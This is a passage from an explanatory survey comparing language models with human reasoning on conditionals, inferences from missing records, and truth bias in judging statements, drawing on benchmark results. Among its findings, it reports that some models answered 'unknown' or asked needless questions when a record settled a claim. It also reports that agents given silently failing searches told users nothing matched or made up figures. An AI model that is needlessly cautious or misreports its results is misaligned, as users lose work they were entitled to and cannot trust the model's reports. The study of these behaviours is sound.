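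The study compared four reasoning models with three ordinary ones. All seven did well when the two labels agreed. When the labels disagreed, the reasoning models mostly followed the Formal one. Ozeki and colleagues measure this as formalist bias, which is the share of answers that match the Formal label minus the share that match the Everyday label on the 120 items whose labels disagree. The score runs from −1 to 1. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b matched the Formal label on 84 per cent of these items and the Everyday label on 9 per cent, for a score of 0.75. The other three reasoning models scored between 0.36 and 0.62. The ordinary models scored between −0.12 and −0.41 when told to reason step by step.

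The negative scores are weaker evidence of everyday reading than they seem, because a model that always said "yes" would score −0.33. The Everyday answer is "yes" in four of the six patterns where the labels disagree. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.29 without step-by-step prompting and −0.41 with it. Even with step-by-step prompting, it matched the Everyday label on only a quarter of the VT and Ross items, where that label is "no". All four reasoning models scored above 0.33, the score a model would get by always saying "no". A habit of saying "no" can't explain their results, because they also said "yes" to nearly every VT item.

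Step-by-step prompting, which lowered most models' scores on generics, had mixed effects here. Without it, the ordinary models matched the Everyday label on 3 per cent of the Ross items and 95 per cent of the cake items. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an earlier study by Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), found similar results in five ordinary models. With the prompting, the Ross figure rose to 50 per cent and the cake figure fell to 80 per cent. In one Ross item, the duty to recycle a bottle becomes a duty to "recycle it or incinerate it at home". The ordinary version of Qwen3 30B rejected this after writing that burning plastic is harmful, which is irrelevant in formal logic.

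Most models rarely answered "undetermined". The reasoning models did so on at most 7 per cent of the items whose labels disagree. The ordinary version of OLMo 3.1 32B did so on 44 per cent, or 20 per cent when it reasoned step by step. The instructions didn't say whether "undetermined" meant that the model can't tell whether B follows or that A doesn't settle whether B is true. In the second sense, "undetermined" is a sensible answer to the CI example, because "It is raining" leaves open whether it is also cold, but that answer counted as a mismatch.

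### The blue car

The reasoning models accepted almost every inference like the one about the blue car. A published response from the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B shows how. The premise was that the Eiffel Tower is not in London, and the conclusion was that if it is in London, Socrates was born in Greece. The model called the claim that the tower is in London P and the claim about Socrates Q, then rewrote "if P, then Q" as "not P, or Q", its definition in textbook logic. The premise is "not P", which makes "not P, or Q" true whether or not Q is true, so the model answered "yes". By the same steps, "2 + 2 is not 5, or there is a blue car outside" is true even if there is no blue car outside.

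People usually expect the two halves of an "if" sentence to be related. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) uses human ratings from an earlier study of sentences such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working." The TV probably will be working, but people find such sentences less acceptable than ones where the first half supports the second. Three of the four ordinary models tested also rated sentences with a supporting link clearly higher, even after allowing for how probable the outcome was. The fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so only after seeing worked examples or reasoning step by step. The models were less consistent than people, but they did respond to relevance when asked how acceptable a sentence was rather than what follows from it.

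### Is the formal answer wrong?

Someone who asks whether B "follows from" A may well mean "follows logically". In that case, "yes" is the right answer about the blue car, and the reasoning models were better at the task. The same problem affected earlier tests that asked what "necessarily" followed or what one could "defeasibly infer".

If the wording is responsible, clearer instructions should change the answers, and they did. When Ozeki and colleagues told the models to use everyday intuition and consider what people would naturally infer, the formalist bias of every reasoning model fell sharply:

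| Reasoning model | No extra instruction | Everyday | Strict formal logic | Choose the better style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

The researchers conclude that instructions give only limited control, because no model became as reliably "everyday" as most became formal. The conclusion holds for the two gpt-oss models, which matched the Everyday label only about half the time even when told to use everyday intuition. But under the same instruction OLMo and Qwen reached about 75 per cent, as high as Llama, an ordinary model, so they can evidently give everyday answers but don't do so by default. The last column shows the results when models were told to decide first whether formal and everyday reasoning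 diverge, then use the more appropriate one. OLMo then matched the Everyday label on 74 per cent of the items, about as often as when told to use everyday intuition, while gpt-oss-20b hardly changed.

The wording can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning also makes many models more literal when the question is about what a speaker believes. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied only how much each model reasoned before answering. In one item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model has to say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes not all boys play. Most listeners would, since someone who knew all the boys were playing would normally say "all". With full reasoning, 30 of 40 open models became less likely to draw this conclusion or the similar one from "or" to "not both". For "some", the drop was 21 percentage points in GPT-5 and 51 in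 Qwen3-32B.

Kou and colleagues also interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and made them answer. Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 36 per cent of the time before it had reasoned, 52 per cent after 128 words or pieces of words, and 1 per cent at the end. Its reasoning seems to have included the everyday reading at first and then led away from it. People may also need extra time to reach a literal reading, as the experiments on "only if" suggest, but those who answered the lawn question at their own pace seldom reached one.

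The effect has exceptions. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V4 drew the "not all" conclusion more often, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.6 when asked what the speaker believes. When asked what follows from the sentence, Claude drew it slightly less often with reasoning. Claude may have been distinguishing between the two questions, as the objection about wording implies it should. Reasoning also helped with remarks that make sense only in context, such as answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" to mean "no". It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one set of indirect answers by 17.5 points.

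Ozeki and colleagues suspect that training on formal problems leads models to read everyday statements as textbook logic does. Evidence from different stages of OLMo 3's training suggests a more complicated explanation. Before any such training, the model took "some" to mean "not all" 76 per cent of the time when it answered without reasoning. After training on examples of written-out reasoning, it did so 40 per cent of the time. But when developers trained the original model using only reinforcement learning on maths, the figure was 78 per cent, so practice at maths isn't enough to cause the change.

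### Whose everyday reasoning?

Ozeki and colleagues took the Everyday labels in the ten-pattern study from well-known discussions in philosophy and linguistics, and left testing them on people to future work. Gemini 3 Flash generated most of the items from a few examples, and annotators with expertise in logic chose the 20 that best represented each pattern. The label for the blue car example probably matches most people's judgments, given the human ratings of irrelevant conditionals. It is less clear that most people would say "It might not be raining" *follows from* "It might be raining", even though they would usually assume it. On that pattern, a model's "no" might match more people's judgments than the label does.

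When researchers do collect human judgements, the strongest models look less literal. For *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people to rate how likely various implied conclusions were. The best models, including the reasoning model GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at inferring "not all" from "some" in sentences from real telephone conversations. But models did little better than chance on less standard implications from the same conversations, such as that a couple who say they live close to the golf course play golf there. In many other cases, models picked the implied conclusion even when the researchers hid the remark that implied it, so they may have been judging what is usually true rather than what the speaker meant.

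## What do language models conclude when a record is silent?

People often conclude that something is false because they know nothing about it. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, describe a man who was sure he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon. When they asked how he knew, he replied, "It's not something that one would forget." They call this a lack-of-knowledge inference. The man assumed he would have remembered a handshake, found no memory of one, and concluded that it hadn't happened. This is a default inference, because a photograph of the handshake would overturn it. A language model that searches a database or a patient's notes and finds nothing has to decide whether to make the same kind of inference.

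### If it were true, I would know

Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975), in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, had earlier built the inference into SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography. They warned that it isn't always safe. If a complete catalogue of Moon rocks lists no basalt, astronauts brought none back. But someone who can't think of a volcano in the United States should probably say "I don't know". People's knowledge can also be complete in one area and patchy around it. Most American adults, for example, in effect make a local closed-world assumption about states. They know the states well enough to be sure that Moldavia isn't one, but they can't rule out a small American town of that name.

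When asked whether Guyana produces rubber, SCHOLAR answered "no" more confidently the more it had stored about Guyana's crops and the more important rubber was in countries known to produce it. People who reason this way can be wrong. One person, asked whether any South American country besides Venezuela had oil, replied that only Venezuela was making money from it. Other countries were also making money from oil, though not as much.

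Gentner and Collins tested the inference on 14 students, who rated how likely various events were on a scale from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one version, they rated how likely it was that someone who had seen an oriole and a starling had also seen a robin. In another, a niece remembered seeing an oriole and a starling but did not remember seeing a robin. Across ten such topics, the average rating fell from 1.26 to −0.78 when the character had no memory of the event. It fell to −1.46 if the character was an expert and only to −0.10 if they were a novice. Having no memory of something memorable, such as a robin, also lowered the ratings more than having no memory of something like a wren.

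Part of the drop may come from the wording. The second version asked how likely it was that the niece had seen a robin *and* forgotten it, which is less likely than having seen one. Wording can't explain the gap between experts and novices, because the question was the same for both. In a second experiment, Gentner and Collins varied how many similar things the character remembered instead of calling them an expert or a novice. They expected a character who remembered five birds to seem better informed than one who remembered two, so that people would treat a missing memory as stronger evidence. People treated it as weaker evidence, which leaves open how they judge whether they know enough about a subject to rely on the inference.

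### When silence is good evidence

Logic textbooks list the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. The usual example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't." Yet scientists argue in much the same way when they conclude that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, proposed that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than invalid ones. Their account uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. In their account, an argument's strength depends on how likely the claim was beforehand and how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended this account to other fallacies.

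Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are allergic to penicillin, and staff never record an allergy that a patient doesn't have. A doctor opens one patient's notes and finds no mention of an allergy. What this tells the doctor depends on how many real allergies the staff record:

| Share of allergies that staff record | Allergic patients with nothing in their notes | All patients with nothing in their notes | Chance that such a patient is allergic |
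|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 905 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |

Before opening the notes, the doctor should have put the chance at 10 per cent. If staff record nearly every allergy, silence lowers it to less than 1 per cent. If they record few, silence hardly changes it. In general, if p is the chance that something is true before anyone looks, and r is the chance that the source would have recorded it, then

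chance that it is true, given silence = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

When r is 1, the result is zero, which is the closed-world assumption. When r is 0, the result is p, so silence leaves the question as open as it was. Most real sources are in between. More searching raises r. For example, if each test of a drug has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a side effect, 50 independent tests have a 99 per cent chance of revealing it. Oaksford and Hahn found that people give more weight to 50 tests than to one.

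Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, apply the same idea to a staff picnic whose organiser reports that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. This means very little if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. They also asked 72 students to rate arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. Silence was always less convincing than a direct statement. For the library, students gave 6.2 out of 10 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as missing, and 4.0 to the argument that it was missing because the catalogue didn't list it as there. For the timetable and the hospital notes, the second kind of argument was more convincing.

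A likely reason is that timetables list the stops a train makes, while people expect a catalogue to flag the books that are out. The meaning of silence therefore depends on which facts a source normally records. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, because Hahn and colleagues chose the sources to differ in completeness but didn't report how complete the students thought each one was.

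Some philosophers instead say that the speaker in the ghost example wrongly shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who doubts ghosts. Hahn and colleagues reply that this explanation assumes what it is meant to explain. If the lack of disproof were a good reason to believe in ghosts, the speaker would have met the burden. It is a bad reason because nobody has a test that would reliably detect a ghost, and because ghosts were unlikely to begin with.

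### One set of facts under three rules

*ClosureBench* tells the model how complete a record is, which anyone relying on a record normally has to judge for themselves. Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios in settings such as hospitals, libraries and finance, each with some facts, at least one rule and a claim to assess. Each scenario appears three times, once each under the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world assumptions, for 960 items in total. The model must answer "true", "false" or "unknown".

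In one scenario, a software service called Service F has passed its unit tests, which are automatic checks on small parts of the code. The rule is that a service may deploy to production (go live for its users) if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The facts include nothing about approval. The claim is that Service F may deploy.

| Assumption | Records that the prompt lists as complete | Right answer |
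|---|---|---|
| Open world | None | Unknown |
| Closed world | All | False |
| Local closed world | Deployment approvals and permissions to deploy | False |

Under all three assumptions, the model first has to check whether the facts imply permission. They don't, because the rule requires an approval that nobody has recorded. Under the open-world assumption, the approval may still exist, so the answer is "unknown". Under the other two, the record of permissions is complete, so a permission that is neither recorded nor implied by the rules doesn't exist, and the claim is false. The typical mistake is to answer "unknown" under the local assumption, even though the prompt explains that a complete record makes the claim false without an explicit denial.

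The right answer changes with the assumption in 192 of the scenarios. In half of these, the local assumption makes the claim false, and in the other half it leaves the claim unknown. The remaining 128 are controls, in which the facts prove the claim or deny it outright. Six models took the test three times each, with these average scores:

| Model | All items | Changing scenarios with all three answers right | Local assumption, complete record | Local assumption, incomplete record |
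|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

The first column makes most of these models look better than they are. A system that ignores the stated assumption and always leaves missing facts unknown would get 672 of 960 items right, or 70 per cent: all 384 control items, the 192 changing items under the open-world assumption and 96 of those under the local one. Yet it wouldn't get all three answers right in any changing scenario. A system that always treats missing facts as false would also get 70 per cent, only slightly below Llama 4 Scout's 71.2 per cent.

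The models had little trouble with the facts and rules. The published scores imply that every model got, on average, at least 125 of the 128 control scenarios completely right, and that Mistral Medium made about 42 mistakes per run, about 41 of them on the local assumption with a complete record. Four of the six models never treated an incomplete record as complete under the local assumption. One of these, Llama 4 Maverick, made almost no mistakes at all, so the items were probably clear. The other three were too cautious, often answering "unknown" when a complete record made the claim false.

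The overall score also hides instability. When the researchers changed a setting to make the models choose their words more randomly, DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall score fell only from 94 to 91 per cent, but its score on the changing scenarios fell from 77 to 61 per cent.

### Asking, choosing a source and updating

Three extensions of *ClosureBench* test whether the same mistakes affect what a model does. In the first, the model has to approve a request, refuse it or ask for more information. Under the local assumption, it should refuse Service F's request to deploy, since the record rules out permission. In such cases, where a complete record justified refusal, both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium still asked for more information 21 to 23 per cent of the time, Mistral Small 39 per cent and Llama 4 Scout 46 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never did.

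An unnecessary question usually does less harm than a wrong approval, and in medicine treating silence as "no" can be dangerous. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) examined scores that doctors use to sort patients by risk. Treating every undocumented finding as normal put about one patient in twelve in too low a risk category, even when the notes were clean. The study also tested a system in which a Claude model only read the notes, and ordinary code worked out whether the documented facts already settled the category. The system then asked only about findings that could change the category. This halved the number of questions, so a system can avoid assuming that missing findings are normal without asking about all of them.

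The second extension splits the facts between two sources, one complete for certain kinds of fact and one partial. The model has to answer, name the right source and classify the absence correctly. Mistral Medium gave the right answer on 92 per cent of these items but got all three parts right on only 79 per cent, so some of its right answers came with the wrong source or classification. DeepSeek V4 Flash was too cautious in the basic test, but here it treated absence from an incomplete source as proof of falsehood 30 per cent of the time.

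The third extension uses 100 conversations in which the facts stay the same but the list of complete records changes. At first no record is complete, so the answer is "unknown". Then all of them are, so the answer becomes "false". Finally the list shrinks, and the answer should stay "false" in the half of the conversations where the list still includes the relevant record and return to "unknown" in the rest.

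Nearly all the models changed their answers when they should have, but several also changed answers they should have kept. Llama 4 Scout dropped a correct "false" in 97 per cent of the conversations where that answer should have stood, Mistral Small in 79 per cent and Mistral Medium in 33 per cent. Scout got exactly half the conversations right, which is what a model would score by starting with "unknown" and changing its answer every time. Sadhu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their conversations about defaults, where models often kept conclusions they should have withdrawn.

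A program wrote the scenarios in *ClosureBench* by filling in templates, so they contain little of the variety of real records. In the extensions, the models never use real tools. No people took the test, so it can't show whether a human clerk with the same instructions would also ask needless questions. It includes no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Other models and unstated rules

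In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested some of the missing developers' models on a related task. They wrote logic programs as sentences such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", and told each model which reading of "not" to use. Many of the programs contain loops like the one in the Nixon diamond, so different readings give different answers. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes on the main set of 120 programs. OpenAI's older o4-mini scored at least 98 per cent on three of the readings but 81 per cent on the one that allows "undefined" as an answer. The three open models scored between 31 and 74 per cent. The leading models can therefore follow a stated convention about "not", at least in programs of this size, so they would probably do well on *ClosureBench* too.

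Bao and colleagues also posed the questions without naming a reading. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on all 120. They gave a definite answer only if it held in every consistent way of resolving the loop, and otherwise answered that the matter couldn't be determined. In the Nixon example, this would mean accepting that he had strong political views and leaving open whether he was a pacifist. This policy is close to sceptical reasoning, except that when a loop has no consistent solution, a sceptical program accepts every claim, whereas these models accepted none.

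In everyday use, the model also has to work out whether a record is complete, because nobody tells it. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests this. One example asks whether any paper at a conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and none of the titles shown does. The answer is "no" if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but "unknown" if it is the top 20 results of a keyword search or an index of the main track only.

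The researchers built 2,500 pairs of items with the same question and the same facts, where the record covers the question in one item but not the other. They tested three small models with no rule, with the rule stated, and with the rule plus an instruction to answer "unknown" by default. The first figure in each cell is how often the model wrongly answered "no", and the second is how often it wrongly answered "unknown":

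| Model | No rule | Rule stated | Rule plus "unknown" by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% / 22% | 27% / 13% | 13% / 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% / 12% | 13% / 20% | 12% / 22% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 76% / 1% | 45% / 5% | 31% / 7% |

Without a rule, all three models answered "no" too readily, whereas most models in *ClosureBench* were too cautious. The two studies share no models, so the difference may come from either the models or the task. Stating the rule helped overall, but the further instruction mostly replaced one kind of mistake with the other.

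In the hardest items, only the type of source showed whether the list was complete. With the rule stated, the models were right on 82 to 100 per cent of the complete lists but on at most 28 per cent of the partial ones. Results on real conference proceedings were similar. When Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only some of the titles, it answered "unknown" 20 per cent of the time without the rule and 3 per cent with it.

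Min and colleagues set the right answers when they built the items and didn't ask people the same questions. People might make the same mistake, since someone who gets a list in reply to a question will often assume it is complete. Without human answers, nobody can tell whether these models make the mistake more often than people or about as often.

### When the search fails

An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, often reasons from a record it created by running a search. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) tested agents on 690 office tasks. Many of the search tools return at most five results. In one failure, a model received five calendar events, assumed there were no others and answered from an incomplete list, although the tool's description mentioned the limit. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, completed 98 per cent of the tasks, but leading models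 still occasionally made mistakes with these capped searches.

An empty result can be even more misleading. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database of people for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. Searching for "vp" returned 28,417 people. Searching for "vice_president" returned none because the database didn't recognise the term, but it gave no error message. The second search would come back empty whether or not such people existed, so r is zero and the result is no evidence. Background knowledge could still expose the problem, since some companies of that size almost certainly have vice presidents.

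Li and colleagues, all affiliated with the company whose service they used to reach the databases, gave twelve models ordinary tasks that led to failures of this kind. The models noticed the problem in 12 per cent of cases and never repaired it. In 41 per cent they told the user that nothing matched, and in another 12 per cent they made up a figure. The tool's description gave only a few examples of the terms the database accepted, so the models guessed, and in all 88 attempts they chose a term it didn't recognise. When the researchers added the full list of accepted terms in a form that software can check, the models chose no unrecognised terms in 89 attempts.

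## Do language models presume that statements are true more than people do?

Someone who finds a statement in a search still has to decide whether to believe it. If Anna said she returned her book on Monday, most people would believe her, probably without wondering whether she was lying. Psychologists disagree about how this happens. Researchers have asked people and language models to judge the same statements, and the earliest chatbots tested judged nearly all of them true.

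### Why people presume honesty

Timothy Levine, who studies deception at the University of Oklahoma, calls his explanation truth-default theory. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, he writes that people assume honesty whenever they communicate, without judging whether each statement is credible. It doesn't occur to them that someone might be lying until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a tip-off from someone else or a statement they already know is false.

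This passive trust is hard to measure, so researchers usually ask people which statements are true and report the truth bias in their answers. Asking this encourages suspicion, so experiments may understate how readily people believe each other in ordinary life.

Suspicion alone wouldn't help people much in detecting lies. In lie-detection experiments, people are right just under 54 per cent of the time on average, slightly better than guessing. Levine thinks they beat chance because a few liars are transparent. Most people lie fairly well. Some seem much more honest than others, but this has little to do with how honest they are. Outside the laboratory, people mostly discover lies afterwards, from evidence or a confession.

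Presuming honesty also works well when most statements are honest. Levine and his colleague Hee Sun Park calculate a judge's overall accuracy like this:

accuracy = (share of honest statements × accuracy on honest statements) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

The trusting librarian and the wary chatbot from the earlier example were equally accurate only because half of the statements they judged were lies. The librarian correctly judged 80 per cent of honest statements and 40 per cent of lies, while the chatbot correctly judged 40 per cent of honest statements and 80 per cent of lies. If only one statement in ten were a lie, the librarian would be right 76 per cent of the time and the chatbot 44 per cent. Someone who always answered "true" would be right 90 per cent of the time but would never catch a lie.

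In a description of his book *Duped*, Levine concludes that truth bias is "not really a bias after all", because passive belief makes people right most of the time. This is a fair defence of everyday trust, since on his account a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. The defence doesn't apply to an experiment in which half of the statements are lies and the participants know it. It also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake could do. A bank that receives a request for a large transfer has good reason to be more suspicious than its customers' average honesty alone would justify.

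Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, compare truth-default theory with the rival adaptive lie detector account, in which people have no special default. They combine the information they have, roughly following Bayes' theorem, and give more weight to clues they consider reliable. A librarian with no useful clue about Anna would rely on the fact that most readers are honest. The two theories often predict the same behaviour, but differ on whether the librarian who believes Anna has judged her honest or has never considered whether she is honest.

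### Does understanding a statement mean believing it?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert went further than Levine. He agreed with the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza that understanding a statement includes believing it, and that people can reject it only afterwards. He added that rejection takes effort. Descartes, by contrast, held that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. If Gilbert is right, nobody can leave a new question open from the start, because they have to believe the answer they are considering, if only for a moment.

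Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, describe the experiment on which Gilbert's case mainly relies. In 1990 he and two colleagues showed people statements that were supposedly about words in the Hopi language, such as "A tica is a fox". The word "true" or "false" followed each one. Sometimes a tone also sounded, and participants had to respond to it quickly. Later, they had to recall which statements were true. These are the shares they recalled correctly:

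| | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 55% | 58% |
| False statements | 55% | 35% |

The interruption affected only the false statements. Gilbert proposed that people had believed every statement as they read it, and that the tone left them too little attention to "unbelieve" the false ones. In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) found that distracted participants believed false information about a criminal defendant and used it when they chose the defendant's sentence. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* applies the idea to people who look up medical advice under stress or time pressure, and who may accept it automatically without going on to question it.

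Hasson and colleagues suspected that the Hopi statements were a special case. Someone who learns that a tica is not a fox still knows almost nothing about what a tica is. The only way to remember this fact is to store "a tica is a fox" with the mental label "false", and an interruption could easily stop someone from adding the label. Learning that a man does not own a television is more informative, because it suggests that he is unusual. When they repeated the experiment with statements about people, the interruption worsened memory for false statements only when learning that they were false was uninformative.

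Their other experiment tested open questions. Students saw a man's photograph with a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best". They either learned at once whether it was true or false, or had to wait to find out. They then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was a word. People recognise a word faster when something related is already on their mind. On average, the students took 626 milliseconds after true statements, 698 when they didn't yet know and 721 after false ones. If people believed every statement until they learned otherwise, they should have responded about as quickly when they didn't yet know as after true statements. The two experiments had only 20 and 16 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that people can understand a statement before deciding whether it is true.

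In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered repeat of the Hopi experiment with statements that varied in plausibility. People did not initially accept the implausible statements and seem to have treated them as false from the start. This is a serious problem for Gilbert's account, in which people judge a statement's plausibility only after believing it.

The dispute continues. Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for Spinozan "Unbelieving" in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned the brains of 70 people during a shell game and report support for Gilbert's extra step. *Belief*, a philosophical defence of Gilbert's view, points out that people draw conclusions from information they took in while distracted, as they do from their beliefs. Opponents can accept both findings and still hold that people don't automatically believe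 every statement. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* explains that on Descartes's account, memory can hold a statement with the label "true", the label "false" or no label, so a person can remember a statement without having decided whether it is true.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, object to the idea that people are naturally gullible. People depend heavily on what others tell them, but speakers can be mistaken and sometimes gain by misleading, so a listener who believed everything would be easy to exploit. Sperber and colleagues therefore argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. This view is compatible to some extent with Levine's theory, despite the apparent conflict. A motive to lie can trigger suspicion only if the listener notices it, so a truth default also needs some vigilance in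 the background.

### Believing hotel reviews

*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared people with early chatbots, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Depending on the instructions, people judged 59 to 64 per cent of statements true, and the models judged 67 to 99 per cent true. People were right 50 to 53 per cent of the time, close to chance. GPT-4 also didn't suspect deception when nobody asked it to judge honesty, which is closer to what Levine means by a truth default than judging a statement true when asked.

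Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, tested eight newer models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them honest and half invented. They used three sets of instructions, which gives 4,800 judgements. The neutral instructions asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. Another set warned that the text might be deceptive, and the third said that half of the texts were. The table gives the share judged true, with the earlier results for comparison:

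| Judge | Neutral | Warning | Told that half are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Markowitz and Hancock) | 64% | not tested | 59% |
| Early chatbots (Markowitz and Hancock) | 99% | 97% | 67% |
| o3, reasoning | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 66.5% | 29% | 39% |
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning | 92.5% | 69% | 74.5% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 94% | 95% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 93% | 85% |
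| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 51.5% | 21.5% |

Much of the original gap between people and chatbots depended on the instructions, as it was 35 points with neutral instructions but only 7 when both were told that half of the statements were lies. The gap may also depend on which models are tested. Barkett and colleagues included GPT-3.5 Turbo to approximate the earlier results, but it judged only 53 per cent of the reviews true under neutral instructions.

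*Reasoning Isn't Enough* reports as its main result that reasoning models were less truth-biased than ordinary ones. It compares three pairs of models, each pair from the same company. On average, the reasoning models judged 59 per cent of the reviews true and the ordinary models 71 per cent. The difference was largest for OpenAI's pair, with o3 at 49.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 at 93 per cent after the warning. But DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was more truth-biased than the ordinary V3 under all three sets of instructions. The averages also leave out o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no partners. Including them reverses the result, to 67 per cent for reasoning models and 64 per cent for ordinary ones.

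Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning interrupts a tendency to accept statements, much like the second step in Gilbert's theory. That might be true of o3, but the results for R1 and o4-mini show that reasoning doesn't reliably do this. They also conclude that even reasoning models are more truth-biased than people, but with neutral instructions three of the eight models judged a smaller share of statements true than people had, and five did when told that half were lies. The human figures come from a wider mix of statements than hotel reviews, so small differences in either direction mean little.

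The researchers describe the models that believed almost everything as sycophantic, meaning they agree with users too readily. But the user in this test hadn't written the reviews or expressed any opinion about them, so the models may have been credulous rather than sycophantic.

### Bias and discrimination

A model can lose its truth bias and still be mediocre at detecting lies. After the warning, o3 correctly judged 74 per cent of the honest reviews and 75 per cent of the invented ones, so it showed almost no bias but still got a quarter of the reviews wrong. With neutral instructions, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly judged 92 per cent of the honest reviews but only 33 per cent of the invented ones. The two models differ much more in bias than in how well they tell honest reviews from invented ones. On d′, the standard measure of that ability, o3 scores about 1.3 and Haiku about 1.0, while the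 people in the earlier study score about 0.1.

GPT-4.1 also distinguished deceptive reviews from truthful ones better than its accuracy suggests. After the warning, it was right 55 per cent of the time, about as often as people usually are. It called only 14 reviews deceptive, but 12 of them were. Its d′ is about 0.9, although a figure based on so few reviews is imprecise. The model seems to have been partly able to tell which reviews were invented, but it called one deceptive only when the evidence was very strong.

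Whether presuming truth is a fault depends on how common lies are. With neutral instructions, o3 judged 67 per cent of reviews correctly and Haiku 62.5 per cent. If nine in ten reviews were honest, and each model's accuracy on honest reviews and on fake ones stayed the same, Haiku would be right 86 per cent of the time and o3 73 per cent. A website that wants to remove fake reviews might still prefer o3, because with neutral instructions it caught 59 per cent of them and Haiku caught a third.

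Even o3's ability to tell honest reviews from deceptive ones may not carry over to other lies. The honest reviews in the collection came from genuine sources, while people wrote the deceptive ones on request, so a model could tell them apart by spotting differences between the two groups of writers. The collection has also been public since 2011, so the models may have seen it in training.

### Instructions can move the bias

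Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tried to improve how well four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, detect deception by giving them theories of deception. The models judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, court trials, interviews with students about cheating, and people's descriptions of their friends. The instructions summarised the main principles of one of seven theories, and in half of the runs the model also received relevant passages from that theory's main publications. The models made 39,200 judgements in total.

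Accuracy was about 54.5 per cent with or without the passages. It ranged from 51 to 59 per cent depending on the theory, but the choice of theory had a much larger effect on bias. The models judged 32 per cent of statements true when the instructions described the verifiability approach, according to which honest people offer details that others could check, and 88 per cent when the instructions described truth-default theory. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories gave the models a rule for answering without evidence, rather than helping them find better evidence.

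Overall, the models judged 58 per cent of the statements true, close to the rate for people, but this figure averages over theories that pushed the models in opposite directions. Even the "baseline" runs, which had no passages, included the summary of a theory. The study therefore can't show whether these newer models share the human bias when nobody tells them how to judge statements.

The kind of statement mattered too. On the interviews about cheating, accuracy ranged from about 30 to 73 per cent depending on the theory. Thirty per cent is well below chance, so some theories led the models to treat signs of honesty as signs of lying.

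### Lying and being wrong

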